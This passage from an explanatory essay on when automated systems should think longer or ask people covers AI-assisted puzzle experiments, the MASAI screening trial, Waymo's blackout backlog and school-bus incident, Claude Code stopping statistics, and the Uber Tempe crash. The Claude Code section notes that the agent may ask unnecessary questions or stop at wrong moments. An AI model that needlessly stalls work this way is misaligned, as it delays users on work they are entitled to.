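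None of these experiments lets a system choose between thinking longer and asking a person. *ThinkJev* mentions asking a person as a use for confidence, but its threshold determines whether the system answers at once or thinks first. Liang and Kawaguchi's fallback is another answer from the same system.

The best policy may combine thinking longer with asking for help. Suppose an error has a loss of 10, thinking has a loss of 1, asking has a loss of 2, and the person asked is wrong 5% of the time. A model that is 70% confident has an expected loss of 3 if it answers now and 2.5 if it asks. If thinking is equally likely to leave it 99% or 71% confident, thinking and then answering also has an expected loss of 2.5. Thinking first and then asking only if its confidence is 71% reduces the expected loss to 2.3.

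That advantage assumes the person remains 95% accurate on the cases the model couldn't settle. If these are hard for people too and the person is wrong on 15% of them, the combined policy has an expected loss of 2.8, which is worse than the 2.5 for thinking and then answering without help. A trial would have to measure both the person's accuracy on those cases and the time left after the model finishes thinking.

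## Field evidence: people, deployed systems and accident investigations

In most of the tests so far, a rule took the system's confidence as an input. Many products instead show the confidence to a person, who decides whether to follow the system's advice and may misread or ignore the number. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments on what helps people catch an AI system's mistakes. The participants were university students paid for each correct answer.

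### How people use a stated probability

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid from eight options. They answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it, either as text or as a heat map of the image. They could change their own answer after each. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised the students' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

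The students were more likely to take the AI's advice when they were less confident in their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had given their own the lowest confidence rating, and 36% of the time if they had given it the highest. Resisting advice helps only when the advice is wrong, so this pattern improves decisions only if people's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

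The other two experiments compared kinds of help. In the first, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten visual puzzles each. One group worked alone. The remaining four saw the AI's answer, each in a different form: by itself, with a written explanation, with a heat map, or with the AI's probability for each option. In the second, 80 students answered ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten. In the table, correcting a wrong answer means rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the right one.

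| Task and help | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

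(The 57% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

On the puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected 30 errors, and students shown explanations corrected 13. The probabilities seem to have helped more, but each group had only 80 chances to correct an error, and the differences in error correction across the four groups that saw the AI's answers were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot, which could also explain the difference.

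Even with the probabilities, the students were only about as accurate as the AI. They were right 60.5% of the time, and accepting every AI answer would have given 60%. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the same students' answers, which took the AI's answer if its top probability exceeded the next one by more than 10 percentage points and otherwise kept the student's. The rule was right 69.5% of the time. The researchers fixed the 10-point threshold before looking at the students' performance, but the result comes from only 20 people. It suggests that the students didn't fully use the information in DCNet's probabilities.

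In the logic experiment, ChatGPT-5 wrote down its confidence in each option, so the results show how people respond to a language model's stated confidence. Students who saw these numbers did no better than those who saw only the answer, and they followed barely more than half of the right answers. The model had often stated very high confidence in wrong answers, so the numbers were of little use for spotting its errors. Explanations worked significantly better in this experiment, and by a wide margin. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reader can check a verbal argument against a verbal question more easily than against a pattern of shapes. The two experiments used different tasks, models and probabilities, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

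The researchers did not calibrate the probabilities in either experiment, so we still don't know whether people would use well-calibrated ones better. The students also may not respond as radiologists or lawyers would. Even in the most successful group, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. A developer who relies on users to catch mistakes would have to measure how many they catch with the actual display.

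### A randomized trial in breast screening

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI-supported group. The software also helped the radiologists with detection. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

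Earlier analyses of the trial found a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If workload means the number of readings, this reduction implies that about 88% of the examinations were read by only one radiologist.

Some cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm, so detecting more cancers would not by itself prove that screening had improved. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and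 1.76 without.

ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses. The arithmetic is right, but the trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening is not worse than the standard by more than an agreed margin. It met that test. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily arise by chance.

The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 73.8% with standard reading, and epocrates reports a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031). The other figures imply that standard screening found about 262 cancers and missed 93, while AI-supported screening found about 338, or 29% more, and missed 82, a sensitivity of about 80%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

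MASAI used working radiologists, unlike the deferral experiments with simulated experts, and its random assignment shows what would have happened without the AI. But it compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how many of the extra detections came from sending the right examinations to a second reader and how many came from the AI's help with reading.

It also doesn't test calibration, because the risk scores only had to rank the examinations usefully. A hospital that wanted to move the threshold, perhaps because it had fewer radiologists, would also need to know how many cancers to expect among the additional examinations that got only one reader. It could calculate that number from calibrated probabilities.

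### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's robotaxis responded. They are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and slow replies added to the congestion.

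*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

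Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's dispatch records list three. The transport agency thinks its own records miss many other problems because staff were busy with the emergency, and says it can't easily separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the outage. The filing shows more than 1,500 stoppages, or about two per car. A summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly gives this figure as the number of stalled robotaxis.

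According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Staffing during the blackout may have been different. But with so few agents per car, a team that copes on ordinary days can fail when the same uncertainty leads all the cars to request help at once.

A company can't work out how many agents it needs from average demand alone. Suppose 3,000 cars each need one minute of an agent's time per hour, at unrelated times. On average, 50 agents are busy, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 70 agents are almost always enough. If all the cars need help in the same minute, the average over the hour is still 50, but 70 agents have to serve 3,000 cars at once.

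For a rough model of the blackout, suppose that the 829 cars in the affected area all reach dark signals and request help at the same time. The other 2,171 cars keep about 36 agents busy, which leaves 34 for the affected area. If each answer takes one minute, the last car waits more than 20 minutes. Cars that get an answer then drive to the next dark signal and request help again. If that drive takes two minutes, the queue never clears. About 730 of the 829 cars are waiting at any moment, and each request waits about 21 minutes for an agent.

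| Change to the model | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 5 minutes |
| Cars ask at one dark signal in ten | 3 minutes |

Asking less often therefore shortens the wait more than hiring another 70 people would. The asking threshold derived earlier also supports asking less often, since it falls as the queue grows.

The real event was milder than this model. The city sent firefighters to the substation at 2:18 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. If the cars had crossed 7,000 signals at a steady rate between those times, they would have made about 32 crossings per minute. The 34 spare agents in the model could have answered a question about every crossing at one minute per answer, so the average rate doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have come in bursts, each answer may have taken longer than a minute, or too few agents may have had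 the right training, since Waymo assigns each request to an agent certified for that task.

Another possibility is that the queue was poorly managed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first, which would be difficult if the system handled every car separately. He calls this speculation. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert interviewed by Fortune (2025), likewise called the event an "operational management failure" and not an apparent software failure in the cars.

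Waymo responded by giving all its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This suits the problem because hundreds of cars were unsure for the same reason, and one message could inform them all. If the cars had been unsure about unrelated obstacles, each would have needed a separate answer.

A car's behaviour while it waits for help also matters. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck must remain safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Stopping is often reasonable for one uncertain car, but hundreds of cars stopped in traffic lanes can block a bus or an ambulance. A calculation made for each car alone leaves out this loss.

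### When the helper gives a wrong answer

An available helper can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. State law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what followed in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

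An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop. No vehicles crashed. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause and did not explain in its preliminary report why the agent answered incorrectly.

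The harm came from how the car used the answer. It had stopped and asked the right question, so more uncertainty would not have helped. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, but the NTSB report doesn't give the car's own probability that the signals were active or describe how the software weighted the reply.

One safeguard is to treat an agent's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car gives a 90% probability that the signals are on, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time. Agents are then 19 times as likely to say "No" when the signals are off as when they are on, so a "No" reduces the odds that they are on from 9:1 to 9:19, or a probability of 32%. If illegally passing the bus has a loss of 100 and waiting needlessly has a loss of 1, the car should still wait.

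It could also ask another agent. A second independent "No" would lower the probability to 2.4%, still above the threshold of 1/101. But two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake, so the second answer could add much less.

This incident was one of a series. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, and that Waymo had recalled its cars for a software update in December. Those reports don't show how often a car asked for help first. Without that number and the number of correct answers, nobody can calculate the agents' error rate, which a car needs to decide when asking is worthwhile.

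### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Usage records can cover far more cases than an investigation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it.

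Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". But an agent can ask more often on complex tasks without being calibrated in the usual sense. Suppose it asks on 5% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones, while its unaided guesses are wrong on 2% and 20% respectively. It would then ask only twice as often on complex tasks, where it was ten times as likely to be wrong. Testing calibration requires the error rates, which the study does not report. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

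The reasons for stopping are also varied.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
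| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Choosing between approaches may depend on what the user prefers, much as the kitchen robot had to ask which bowl to use. An agent that lacks a password can't proceed, so stopping to ask for one requires little ability to judge its own accuracy. People most often interrupt to supply missing context, and some of them may be answering a question that the agent should have asked. A language model assigned these categories, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations by hand.

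The records also show that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. In about 20% of sessions, new users let the agent run without approving each action. Among users with 750 sessions, that share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. An agent that fails to ask can therefore do more work on a wrong assumption before anyone notices.

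How much this matters depends on whether someone can undo the mistake. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents on Anthropic's public platform, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents may be right to ask rarely before reversible actions. The study doesn't report how often they asked before irreversible ones, and an average over all tasks could look acceptable even if they asked too rarely in those cases.

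### Changing labels and delayed braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

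| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
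| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown the woman moving towards the car's lane, whatever the label. If the software could not tell what the object was and labelled it "other", it made a definite forecast that the object would stay still. McAllister and colleagues had described this problem the year before, in which one stage of a driving system passes on its best guess without the uncertainty.

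Better use of that uncertainty could have left enough time to brake. When the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with the software's limits on the force of automatic braking and how quickly that force could build up. Even a 5% predicted chance of the object entering the lane would have been well above the braking threshold of 1/101 (about 1%) used earlier.

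The software finally predicted a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and calculate another path, or so that the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was in effect a decision to think longer, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. With only about 22 metres left before impact, no check could justify using that much distance. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

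Removing the delay alone would not have slowed the car much. If it had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact within its usual limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 miles per hour, instead of 39, because the braking force had to build up gradually. Full braking without those limits could have brought it almost to a halt. But the software was programmed not to use maximum braking when it calculated that it could not avoid a collision. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually. That rule did not account for the benefit of making a collision less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

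The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than any of this. She had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. Fortune (2019) reports that it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. The software relied on the operator to act when its predictions were uncertain, but did not warn her of that uncertainty in time.

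One well-documented crash proves that such a failure can happen. Engineers can then check their own software for the same fault, such as discarding an object's past movement when its label changes. But with only one crash of a given kind on record, the long-run average for the same amount of driving could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes. Accident investigators also see a biased sample. If the same software had mislabelled a cyclist who stayed out of the car's lane, or had been unsure about a pedestrian and braked in time, there would have been no crash to investigate.

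After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the engineers already knew the details of that crash, and the claim doesn't show how often the new version would brake for harmless objects, the problem that had led Uber to add the one-second delay.
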